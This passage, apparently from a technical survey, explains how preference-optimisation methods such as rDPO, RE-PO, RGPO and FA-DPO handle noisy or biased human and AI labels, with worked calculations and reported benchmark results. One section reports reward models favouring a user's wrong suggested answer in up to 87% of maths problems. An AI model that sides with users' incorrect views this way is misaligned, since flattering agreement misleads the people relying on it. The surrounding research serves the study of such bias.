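With $\bar\varepsilon = 0.2$, the extra term is $-0.25m$ for the reliable source and $+0.25m$ for the unreliable one. If every pair is equally likely to go to either source, the two terms cancel on average and the loss is unbiased.

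The errors from using a single flip rate do not cancel if the sources judged different material. Suppose the reliable source labelled questions about code, the unreliable one labelled poems, and people truly prefer the better answer 90% of the time in both. The recorded shares are 86% for code and 62% for poems. Correcting both with a rate of 20% gives a target of 110% for code, so the margin grows without limit. For poems the target is 70%, which gives a margin of 0.85 instead of the true 2.20. The exact likelihood has the same problem, because its predicted share can't exceed 80% when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The correction fails in the same way when flips depend on content.

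Even when the average is unbiased, ignoring the sources loses information. For two answers of similar quality, a label with flip rate $\varepsilon$ carries $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times the Fisher information of a clean label. (Fisher information determines how precisely a large sample can estimate a parameter.) This factor is 0.81 for the reliable source and 0.09 for the other, or 0.45 on average if the developer knows which source each label came from. If the labels are pooled at a 20% flip rate, the factor is only 0.36, so the developer needs 25% more labels for the same precision. Discarding the unreliable half would be better than pooling, since the reliable half alone contributes 0.405 per original label. The loss is greater for clear preferences: where people prefer one answer 90% of the time, pooling takes about 1.9 times as many labels as keeping track of the sources.

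Knowing both flip rates does not automatically improve rDPO. If the developer enters 5% for one source and 35% for the other, the loss is unbiased for every pair, but dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ magnifies the unreliable labels about three times as much as the reliable ones. For answers of similar quality, the estimate has 2.2 times the variance of the pooled version. Multiplying each source's loss by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ corrects the weighting. The exact likelihood requires no such adjustment because, at a margin of zero, it already gives a label from the reliable source a weight of 0.45 and one from the unreliable source 0.15.

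## Estimating how reliable each source is

Tracking which source each label came from helps only if the developer knows how often each source is wrong, and preference datasets rarely include verified answers to check against. Most methods therefore estimate reliability from the labels themselves, by measuring how often a source agrees with other sources or with the language model being trained.

### Reliability from agreement alone

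The approach began with medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted the error rates of individual observers in cases where nobody knows the patient's true answer. Their method uses expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between inferring hidden quantities and refitting the parameters:

1. Guess the true answers, for instance by majority vote.
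2. Score each observer against the guesses.
3. Recompute how probable each answer is, giving better observers more say.
4. Return to step 2 until the numbers settle.

A small case shows why agreement carries enough information. Suppose three annotators label the same preference pairs, and annotator $k$ is right with probability $\eta_k$, whatever the others do. Let $u_k = 2\eta_k - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one who guesses. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

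$$2\,P(j \text{ and } k \text{ agree}) - 1 = u_j u_k.$$

Three annotators give three equations in three unknowns. If the agreement rates are 77% for the first and second, 63.5% for the first and third, and 59% for the second and third, the products $u_1u_2$, $u_1u_3$ and $u_2u_3$ are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.18. Then $u_1 = \sqrt{0.54 \times 0.27 / 0.18} = 0.9$, and the reliabilities are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65. With only two annotators, there would be one equation for two unknowns.

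The reliabilities also determine how to combine conflicting labels. If both answers are equally likely to be better before any labels are seen, each vote counts in proportion to $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which is 2.9, 1.4 and 0.6 for these three annotators. When the other two both disagree with the first annotator, the first therefore outvotes them and is right 72% of the time.

### Crowd-BT

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels for the same item. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, relaxed this for rankings. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each item $i$ a Bradley–Terry score $s_i$ and each annotator a reliability $\eta_k$. The probability that annotator $k$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

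$$\eta_k\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j - s_i).$$

This is the exact likelihood for a known flip rate, with a separate rate $1-\eta_k$ for each annotator. Each item appears in many comparisons, so the scores connect annotators who never judged the same pair. If an annotator guesses, $\eta_k = 0.5$ and the expression equals 0.5 for any scores, so those labels have no influence on the scores. If an annotator is nearly always wrong, $\eta_k$ is close to zero and the model treats each label as evidence for the opposite preference.

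Chen and colleagues fit the model by alternately estimating scores and reliabilities, starting from $\eta_k = 1$ for everyone. In a simulation with an average reliability of two thirds, Crowd-BT put 87% of item pairs in the right order and plain Bradley–Terry 80%. They then asked 624 crowd workers which of two texts was harder to read, and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents. Most of these workers were reliable, so there was less to correct. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, against 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry.

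### RE-PO: the trained model as the reference

An answer written by a language model typically appears in only a few comparisons, often just one. A free score for each answer would therefore be estimated from almost no data. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the free scores with the margin of the model being trained, so each label is checked against what the model has learned from other prompts.

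They attach a hidden variable $z_i$ to every label, equal to 1 if the label matches the true preference and 0 if the label reverses it. The reliability of source $k$ is the probability that $z_i = 1$ for its labels. The steps for the DPO version are as follows.

**E-step.** Given the current model and reliabilities, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability that label $i$ is correct:

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma(m_i)\,\eta_k}{\sigma(m_i)\,\eta_k + \sigma(-m_i)\,(1-\eta_k)}.$$

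In log-odds, this is the sum of the evidence from the model and the evidence from the source, $\log\frac{w_i}{1-w_i} = m_i + \log\frac{\eta_k}{1-\eta_k}$.

**Policy update.** The language model then trains on the weighted loss

$$w_i\,L(m_i) + (1-w_i)\,L(-m_i),$$

where $L(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ as before. This has the form of conservative DPO, but each pair has its own flip probability, $1-w_i$, which changes as training proceeds.

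**Reliability update.** In full EM, the new $\eta_k$ is the average of $w_i$ over all the labels from source $k$. Recomputing that average over the whole dataset after every step would be slow, so RE-PO keeps a moving average over small batches:

$$\eta_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\eta_k + \alpha\,\bar w_k,$$

where $\bar w_k$ is the source's average posterior in the current batch. Cao and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.1$ and start every source at 0.9. If a source's labels in the first batch had an average posterior of 0.7, its reliability would drop to 0.88.

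If the model gives a label a probability of 0.3, the label's posterior is $0.27/(0.27+0.07) = 0.79$ when it comes from a source with $\eta = 0.9$, and $0.18/(0.18+0.28) = 0.39$ when it comes from a source with $\eta = 0.6$. The target therefore favours the recorded winner in the first case and the other answer in the second.

Both labels here move the model towards the recorded preference, although Cao and colleagues describe a label with a low posterior as reversing the update, towards the true preference. The gradient weight of the loss is $w_i - \sigma(m_i)$, which is 0.49 for the first label and 0.09 for the second, compared with 0.70 under plain DPO. The second target of 0.39 is below one half but above the model's current 0.3, so the step still moves slightly towards the recorded label. The same holds for any source with $\eta$ above one half as long as $w_i$ is up to date, because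 the weight is then identical to that of the exact likelihood. RE-PO discounts a suspect label heavily, but any correction has to come from the other pairs. If the model could memorise this one pair in isolation, three full rounds of EM would take its probability for the recorded label from 0.30 to 0.39, 0.49 and 0.59.

In the DPO version, every margin is zero at the first step. The posterior probability that a label is correct then equals the current reliability estimate for its source, so the reliability update leaves the estimates unchanged. The estimates begin to diverge only after the model has learned something from all the sources together.

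The method also works with other losses. Cao and colleagues turn any preference loss into a probability by taking the sigmoid of the loss on the reversed label minus the loss on the recorded one. This recovers Bradley–Terry exactly for DPO, but it produces a somewhat different objective for IPO, whose squared loss has no probabilistic interpretation.

### When the estimates converge

Cao and colleagues prove that the full reliability update converges to the true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that data are unlimited, that the model is perfectly calibrated (its probabilities equal the true preference probabilities), and that these probabilities are not all one half. Under these assumptions, the expected log-likelihood is strictly concave in $\eta_k$, so it has a single peak, which is at the true value. Each EM update moves the estimate towards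 that peak.

For example, suppose that in every pair one answer has a 95% probability of being truly preferred, the model estimates this probability correctly, and a source has a true reliability of 0.7. The source's labels match the model's favoured answer on $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 68\%$ of pairs. Starting from $\eta = 0.9$, the posterior probability that a label is correct is 0.99 if it matches the model's favoured answer and 0.32 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.78. The next two rounds give 0.72 and 0.70.

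The calibration assumption is very strong, since a model that already gave the true preference probabilities would not need to be trained on the labels. In practice, the model is trained on the same labels it is used to check. If it memorises them and gives every recorded label a probability of 0.98, every posterior is close to 1 and every source looks nearly perfect.

Results were more encouraging in a controlled test. Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels on UltraFeedback pairs as the truth, randomly flipped different shares of them in copies of the dataset, and trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, both for a single annotator and for two annotators when only one became noisier. However, the random flips matched the method's assumption about errors.

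### How RE-PO performed

For the main experiment, Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each on pairs of its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers on 805 prompts. They applied RE-PO to DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO. The last two need no reference model. SimPO divides log-probabilities by answer length, and CPO adds a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent. For DPO, "smoothed" means conservative DPO.

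| Loss | Mistral: standard | Smoothed | RE-PO | Llama: standard | Smoothed | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight comparisons, by 3.4 points on average, but simple smoothing beat RE-PO in two of them. Robust DPO scored 28.1 on Mistral and 37.3 on Llama, slightly below plain DPO. Hölder-DPO, whose loss gives extreme outliers no influence, scored 30.1 and 39.3.

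These datasets don't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated every label as coming from one virtual annotator. With a single source, RE-PO amounts to the exact likelihood with a flip rate learned during training. The table is therefore good evidence for that loss, but it does not test whether RE-PO can tell sources apart.

The largest gain, seven points for DPO on Mistral, also seems to depend on the starting reliability, which was 0.9. Starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave win rates of 30.9%, 31.1% and 31.4%, gains of two to three points. A win rate near 30% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the peak at 0.9 may be partly luck.

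MultiPref's training data identify 227 annotators, which allows a test with real sources. With a separate reliability estimate for each annotator, RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 28.8 to 31.8 on Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 on Llama. The gains were similar with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge. However, Cao and colleagues did not run RE-PO on MultiPref with a single estimate shared by all annotators, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from distinguishing between them.

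Individual posteriors can help identify labels that are likely to be wrong. One UltraFeedback prompt asked for the topic of a text about a film and allowed only a number from 1 to 14 as the answer. The chosen answer gave the right number, then invented a long series of further texts and classified several of them wrongly. The rejected answer gave the same number and a brief explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of 0.037 that this label was correct.

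### RGPO: several labels for each pair

MultiPref has four labels per pair, so it also suits Dawid and Skene's original approach. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies that approach to language models in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

RGPO estimates reliability before training starts. For each pair, it assumes a hidden truth $t$ with three possible values: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each annotator $j$ has a three-by-three confusion matrix, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability of giving label $k$ when the truth is $t$. With $\pi_t$ for the overall frequency of each truth and $y_{ij}$ for annotator $j$'s label on pair $i$, the posterior is

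$$\gamma_{it} \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}.$$

EM alternates between computing this posterior and re-estimating the matrices. The matrices capture habits that a single reliability score would miss. For example, some annotators choose "tie" to avoid committing themselves, and others pick a side even when two answers are equally good.

The most probable truth becomes the training label, and RGPO drops the pair if that truth is a tie. Each annotator's reliability score $q_j$ is the average of the matrix's three diagonal entries. RGPO uses these scores to weight the remaining pairs by how far the annotators agree. It leaves out tie votes, computes the reliability-weighted share of votes for each answer, and takes the entropy $H_i$ of the two shares, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The pair's DPO loss is then multiplied by

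$$\tilde s_i = \tfrac12\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{1-H_i}{\lambda}\right) + 1\right].$$

At the default setting, $\lambda = 1$, this formula gives weights only from 0.50 to 0.88, so an evenly split pair still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one. A three-to-one vote among equally reliable annotators has a weight of 0.59, which falls to 0.55 if the dissenter scores 0.8 and the other three score 0.6. Reliability therefore matters mainly through its effect on the inferred label.

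RGPO estimates reliability by comparing annotators with one another. This requires several labels per pair, but the language model's mistakes can't affect the estimates. RE-PO checks labels against the model being trained, so it can work with one label per pair, but its estimates are only as accurate as that model.

### How RGPO performed

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with DPO, SimPO and IPO on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the helpfulness labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The baselines used labels from an unweighted vote. RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all twelve comparisons, and eight of the gains were statistically significant. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder prompts, it raised ten results and lowered two.

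RGPO improved DPO modestly. On MultiPref, Llama's length-controlled win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% and Qwen's from 50.8% to 52.0%. On HelpSteer2, DPO alone lowered Qwen's win rate from 49.1% to 44.3%, and adding RGPO raised it only to 46.4%, so Qwen still did better on this measure without preference training. The largest gains came with SimPO, which was unstable on HelpSteer2.

Huang and colleagues also removed each component in turn, for DPO with Llama on MultiPref. Without the reliability estimates the win rate fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, almost back to plain DPO. Without the entropy weights it was 37.5%. Estimation thus provides most of the benefit, but it changes two things at once: which answer wins and which pairs stay in the data. The share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% under the plain vote to 29% under RGPO, so RGPO trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. (Training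 time per epoch fell by 19%, in line with the smaller dataset.)

Dropping close calls might help no matter how they are identified. To check this, Huang and colleagues discarded the labels that annotators had marked as unsure or as guesses, which gave 36.1%. But this removed only 4% of the labels. A fairer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes.

The results also vary erratically with $\lambda$. The best length-controlled win rate, 39.1%, came at $\lambda = 3$, where the weights are nearly equal, while $\lambda = 2.5$ gave 36.4%. Differences this large between neighbouring settings suggest that random variation between runs is about as large as RGPO's gain over DPO.

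HelpSteer2 does not include annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a proxy for its annotator. This gave six proxies with estimated reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70. They point out that the proxies differ systematically, for example in their average scores. But one position may contain labels from many people, and pairs with fewer labels leave the later positions empty, so the differences may partly reflect which pairs received more labels.

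### What agreement cannot reveal

Some facts about reliability cannot be inferred from the labels alone. In the three-annotator equations, changing the sign of every $u_k$ leaves every product the same. Annotators who are right 95%, 80% and 65% of the time therefore agree exactly as often as annotators who are right 5%, 20% and 35% of the time. The usual solution is to assume that most sources are better than chance.

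Chen and colleagues simulated what happens when that assumption is false. With an average reliability of one third, Crowd-BT ordered only 11% of pairs correctly, worse than plain Bradley–Terry at 17%, because it had learned the reverse ranking with high confidence. Its accuracy rose to 90% when the starting reliabilities were set using five pairs with known answers per annotator. RE-PO depends on a similar assumption. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could make it treat wrong labels as reliable, and argue that their instruction-tuned models avoid this. In the DPO version, however, the margins start at zero, so the model's existing judgement has no direct effect at the start, and the starting reliability of 0.9 favours the labels over their reversal.

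It is also hard to separate label errors from real differences in people's preferences. In the earlier example, two sources with flip rates of 5% and 35% record a 90% preference as 86% and 62%. They would record the same percentages if people preferred the better answer 86% of the time, the first source never erred and the second erred 33% of the time. Distinguishing these two cases requires pairs on which people are nearly unanimous. It is therefore easier to rank the sources than to estimate their exact reliabilities. RE-PO's estimates on MultiPref fit this pattern. When Cao and colleagues raised the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99, most of the estimates moved closer to 1, but a group of annotators still had low estimates.

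A simpler difficulty is estimating the reliability of annotators with few labels. Even if the right answers were known, 10 labels from someone with a reliability of 0.8 would leave a standard error of 0.13. Huang and colleagues found that the MultiPref annotators with scores below 0.4 had mostly labelled very little. RE-PO errs in the other direction, keeping estimates too close to their starting value. If an annotator's 10 labels fall into 10 different batches, the starting value still makes up 35% of the moving average. One remedy is a prior, which pulls uncertain estimates towards a typical value until there is enough evidence. Chen and colleagues use one in a version of Crowd-BT that processes labels one at a time.

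Shared errors distort reliability estimates the most, because these methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose two AI judges always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, while a third judge errs independently and is right 90% of the time. Each of the first two agrees with the third on 66% of pairs. From these agreement rates, the three-annotator equations give a reliability of 1.0 for each of the identical judges and 0.66 for the third, which is the most accurate.

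Real AI judges are not identical, but their errors overlap a great deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a departure from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error. With $n$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

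independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Majority voting reached 72.0%, practically the same as the best single judge at 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

Better aggregation hardly helped, as Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. In a test on preference pairs, the judges together were again worth two independent votes. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous items, since people also disagreed about many of them. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling product data, found a similar overlap, with 21 combinations of model and prompt worth 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation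 of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for an existing judge.

### Disagreement that is not error

Every estimator so far assumes that each pair has one true preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Diverging Preferences*, a study of the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They found that annotators chose opposite winners in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

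They sorted the causes into ten categories, using 100 disagreements from each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new ones from each to check that they applied the categories consistently. A disagreement could have several causes. Verbosity contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous requests contributed to 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or judge differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. In one MultiPref case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators disagreed over whether a 356-word or a 53-word reply was better, though neither choice is a mistake.

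A reliability estimate based on agreement with the majority would count a difference in preference as a mistake. An annotator might agree with the majority on 60% of pairs but prefer concise answers in the other 40%, where the majority prefers detailed ones. This annotator's estimated reliability would be 0.6. If annotators chose by length in every pair, it would be close to zero, and Crowd-BT would reverse this annotator's labels, treating a consistent preference for concise answers as evidence that people want detail.

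Huang and colleagues anticipate the objection, writing that their latent preference "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" but is a statistical estimate combining conflicting labels. This describes the inferred label fairly, and removing ties does keep many contested pairs from training the model towards either response. But this interpretation changes what the reliability score means. If the latent label only summarises what annotators tend to say, a low score shows that an annotator is unusual, and it is unclear why unusual annotators should have less influence.

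Zhang and colleagues propose modelling disagreement with a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer. A high variance signals that people will differ about the answer. On MultiPref, this model predicted individual preferences as accurately as a standard reward model (66% for both) and was better at identifying contested pairs, scoring 0.62 against the standard model's 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. That is still too low to sort individual pairs reliably. A developer who wants to protect minority preferences could optimise for the source for which the model performs worst, instead of weighting sources by agreement.

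Another option is to compare annotators with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest scoring people on whether they give the same answer at different times, under different wordings and with the options in a different order, and weighting their labels by that score. This would reduce the weight of someone who answers at random without penalising someone who always prefers brevity. The method requires repeated questions, which most datasets lack, and it can't detect a consistent mistake such as always choosing the more confident answer.

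### Combining human and AI labels

Because AI judges share many errors, a modest number of human labels can add information that more AI judges would not. Human checks can also supply the kind of known answers that let Crowd-BT avoid a reversed ranking. If a developer checks 100 randomly chosen labels from a judge with a reliability of 0.8, the estimate of that reliability has a standard error of 0.04 and does not depend on agreement with other judges.

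One reliability for all of a judge's labels may still be too coarse. The guided AI labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, matched verified ones more often on objective questions than on subjective ones. That makes it useful to direct human effort to the pairs where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in several steps:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair.
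2. A reward model trains on those labels, then scores the same pairs.
3. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
4. It keeps labels at the top of the ranking and reverses those at the very bottom, where the reward model strongly disagrees.
5. People label pairs from just above the reversed ones, and the reward model trains again on their corrections together with the trusted AI labels.

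On Anthropic-HH and on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, this approach matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. Models trained by DPO on the resulting data outperformed those trained on the fully human-labelled data, possibly because the human labels also contain errors.

Like Cleanlab, the ranking misses consistent mistakes. If the AI always favours longer answers, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the wrong labels will rank near the top, where people check less than 0.1% of the data.

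## Errors that depend on what the answers say

Corrections that assume a single flip rate also fail when labellers are biased towards longer answers. Suppose that one answer in every pair is clearly better, and anyone who reads both will choose it. For 30% of labels, however, the labeller picks the longer answer without reading either. The label is then always right when the better answer is longer, but wrong 30% of the time when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, the average flip rate is 15%.

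Robust DPO (rDPO) trains towards a target of $(p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $p$ is the recorded share of labels for an answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the targets for the better answer are

$$\frac{0.70-0.15}{0.70} = 0.79 \quad\text{(shorter)}, \qquad \frac{1.00-0.15}{0.70} = 1.21 \quad\text{(longer)}.$$

Both should be 1. They average 1, but the gap between them, due entirely to length, has grown from 0.30 to 0.43. The correction divides every difference between recorded shares by $1-2\varepsilon$, so it magnifies the effects of both length and quality. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports a similar failure in simulations, where flips tied to an irrelevant feature pulled DPO's estimate away from the true preference.

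A correction has to model the cause of the errors to work. Let $q$ be the true share of people who prefer the longer answer. The careless labels all go to that answer, so its recorded share is $0.7q + 0.3$. Solving for $q$ gives the correct values, 1 where the longer answer is better and 0 where it is worse. To make this correction, the developer has to know that length decides 30% of the labels.

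### Which features sway labellers

Real labellers favour longer answers. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) measured this in MultiPref. An answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). Answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, beat unformatted ones about as often. These figures mix bias with quality, since a longer answer may also contain more of what the user needs.

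The preference for longer answers is weaker in some other datasets. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that an AI labeller following the rule "prefer the longer answer" reproduced 57% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and 58% in PRISM. Guessing would reproduce half of the labels in each dataset.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that influence which answer people prefer, without choosing the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's numerical representation into a few recognisable features, on the differences between paired answers. A language model then described each feature, and a regression estimated its effect on an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. In Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting raised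 the win rate by 19 points and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In Anthropic-HH, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14.

The same feature can help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic-HH. Chatbot Arena's users liked an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature tested. A single correction for "informality" would therefore be wrong for at least one of these datasets.

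All these effects are correlations, and some arise only from the particular prompts used. In Community Alignment, another preference dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that the topic was irrelevant to those prompts. A model trained on these preferences could still learn to avoid the topic when it is relevant.

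AI labellers also tend to favour answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions to which the user had added a suggested answer. Among the questions that a reward model otherwise judged correctly, it favoured a wrong suggestion on 22% to 55% of general-knowledge questions and 25% to 87% of school maths problems. In one model family, the rate on maths fell with size, from 60% at 0.6 billion parameters to 25% at 8 billion.

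Human labels may be one source of this flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that raters favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, though this is still conjecture. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) offers a similar guess, that labellers may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong.

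### FA-DPO: a flip probability for each pair

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary with the content of the pair. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), models labelling in two stages. First, the labeller forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model. Then something external, such as distraction or tampering, may flip the recorded label. The loss is the exact likelihood with a separate flip rate $\varepsilon$ for each pair.

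A logistic regression supplies this probability:

$$\varepsilon = \sigma(\omega \cdot h + \omega_0).$$

The vector $h$ holds six features of the pair: the average and the absolute difference of each of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities under the model being trained, and implicit rewards, $\beta s_\theta(y)$. Long answers are more work for an annotator, improbable text tends to be hard to read, and a small reward difference suggests that the choice between the answers is close.

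FA-DPO can reverse a label, unlike corrections that use a single flip rate below one half. Suppose the policy assigns a label a probability of 0.3 and the flip model estimates a flip probability of $\varepsilon = 0.8$. The gradient weight is −0.20, so the update moves the policy towards the answer labelled as rejected. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the weight is zero and the pair has no effect.

The flip model and the policy train on the same loss, in alternation:

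1. Train the policy with plain DPO as a warm-up.
2. Take a batch, hold the policy fixed, and update the flip model's weights $\omega$.
3. Hold the flip model fixed and update the policy.
4. Return to step 2 with a new batch.

The warm-up is essential because the flip model, like RE-PO's reliability estimates, cannot learn while every margin is zero. The slope of the loss with respect to $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $2\sigma(m) - 1$, which is zero when $m = 0$. After the warm-up, labels that contradict the policy raise the flip probability of pairs with similar features, and labels that agree lower it. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 77% to 85% without the warm-up and 97% to 99% with it.

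### What the consistency theorem assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that the FA-DPO loss on flipped data has the same minimum as the DPO loss on clean data, provided that the flip probability of every pair is known and none equals one half. They also prove that gradient descent converges quickly to the flip model's true weights $\omega$ if the features vary enough, the policy already gives the true preference probabilities, and those probabilities stay away from one half.

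One theorem shows that a correct flip model leads to a correct policy, and the other shows that a correct policy leads to a correct flip model. Neither shows that alternately updating the two will make them correct if both start out wrong.

The choice of features also limits what the flip model can represent. The order of the answers is arbitrary, so Xu and colleagues use only features that stay the same when the answers are swapped. The length features measure how far apart the two lengths are, but not which answer is longer. The model can therefore learn that people make more mistakes on long answers, but not that they tend to prefer the longer one. With length features alone, it would assign a flip rate of 15% to both cases in the opening example and widen the gap just as rDPO does.

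A bias towards longer answers requires two flip rates for each pair, one for when the longer answer is better and one for when the shorter answer is. In the opening example these are 0% and 30%. A single rate below one half can only move the recorded share closer to 50%, whereas a length bias can also move it further away. For example, if 30% of labels follow length and the better answer is longer, a true share of 90% becomes a recorded share of 93%.

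### How FA-DPO performed

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a dataset in which the chosen and rejected answers differ much more. They used the same features to build a random logistic model of label flips and reversed every label with a flip probability above 0.8, adjusting the model so that 10% to 40% of labels changed. FA-DPO then had to learn the pattern from length features alone.

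The table gives results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, with no added flips and with 40% of labels flipped. Accuracy is the percentage of clean test pairs that the policy ranks correctly. The win rate is measured against the model before preference training, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Method | UltraFeedback: accuracy | Win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
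| DPO | 68.2 → 51.9 | 67.0 → 64.4 | 98.9 → 58.6 | 87.0 → 26.9 |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2 → 53.9 | 66.7 → 67.1 | 99.2 → 60.9 | 88.4 → 49.1 |
| rDPO | 70.1 → 47.7 | 65.6 → 57.8 | 96.8 → 56.8 | 77.3 → 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 → 70.8 | 66.9 → 69.8 | 99.6 → 98.8 | 88.7 → 78.6 |

FA-DPO lost almost no accuracy, while the other methods fell close to chance on UltraFeedback. Its win-rate advantage was large on HH_Golden, but on UltraFeedback it led conservative DPO by less than three points. With larger models on UltraFeedback and 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's win rate was 68.5% with Llama-3.1-8B and 59.0% with Mistral-7B, compared with 56.1% and 35.4% for plain DPO.

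The test suits FA-DPO unusually well because the flips came from a model of the same form as its own, and length features alone were enough to estimate the flip probabilities with a correlation of 0.94. The flips were also deterministic, so every pair above the threshold had a wrong label. A method that can identify these pairs can reverse their labels and learn as much from them as from correctly labelled pairs. This probably explains why FA-DPO was slightly more accurate on UltraFeedback with 40% flips than with 10%.

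The runs without added flips are the only test on natural errors. In those runs, FA-DPO ranked pairs more accurately than the other methods, by 2.3 points on UltraFeedback and 0.4 on HH_Golden. Its win rates were within half a point of the best alternative on both datasets, so it made no clear difference to answer quality.

### A taste for length and an error caused by length

Even a flip model with the right form could not always distinguish errors from sincere preferences using the labels alone. The labels in the opening example also fit an account with no errors, in which 30% of people sincerely prefer a longer answer to a better one. Every label has the same probability under both accounts, so collecting more labels would not show which is true. The choice matters because the trained model should ignore length if the preference for it comes from errors, and give it some weight if the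 preference is sincere.

Ferrara and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, annotator $k$ adds a personal bias $\theta_k$ to the reward of any answer with some attribute, such as being long. The probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) + \theta_k\,[\delta(y_1) - \delta(y_2)]\big),$$

where $\delta(y)$ is 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 otherwise. Now add a constant $c$ to the reward of every long answer and subtract $c$ from every annotator's bias. The two changes cancel in every comparison. If annotators have enough comparisons in common, the labels show how much more one of them favours length than another, but they never determine the average bias.

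A small $c$ has a large effect on the trained model because it multiplies the odds of a long answer, relative to the same answer without the attribute, by $e^{c/\beta}$. For $c = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, that is a factor of about 150.

This difficulty predates DPO. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an agent's behaviour does not split uniquely into a goal and a way of pursuing it. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this, so inferring what the agent wants requires an assumption from outside the data about what counts as a mistake.

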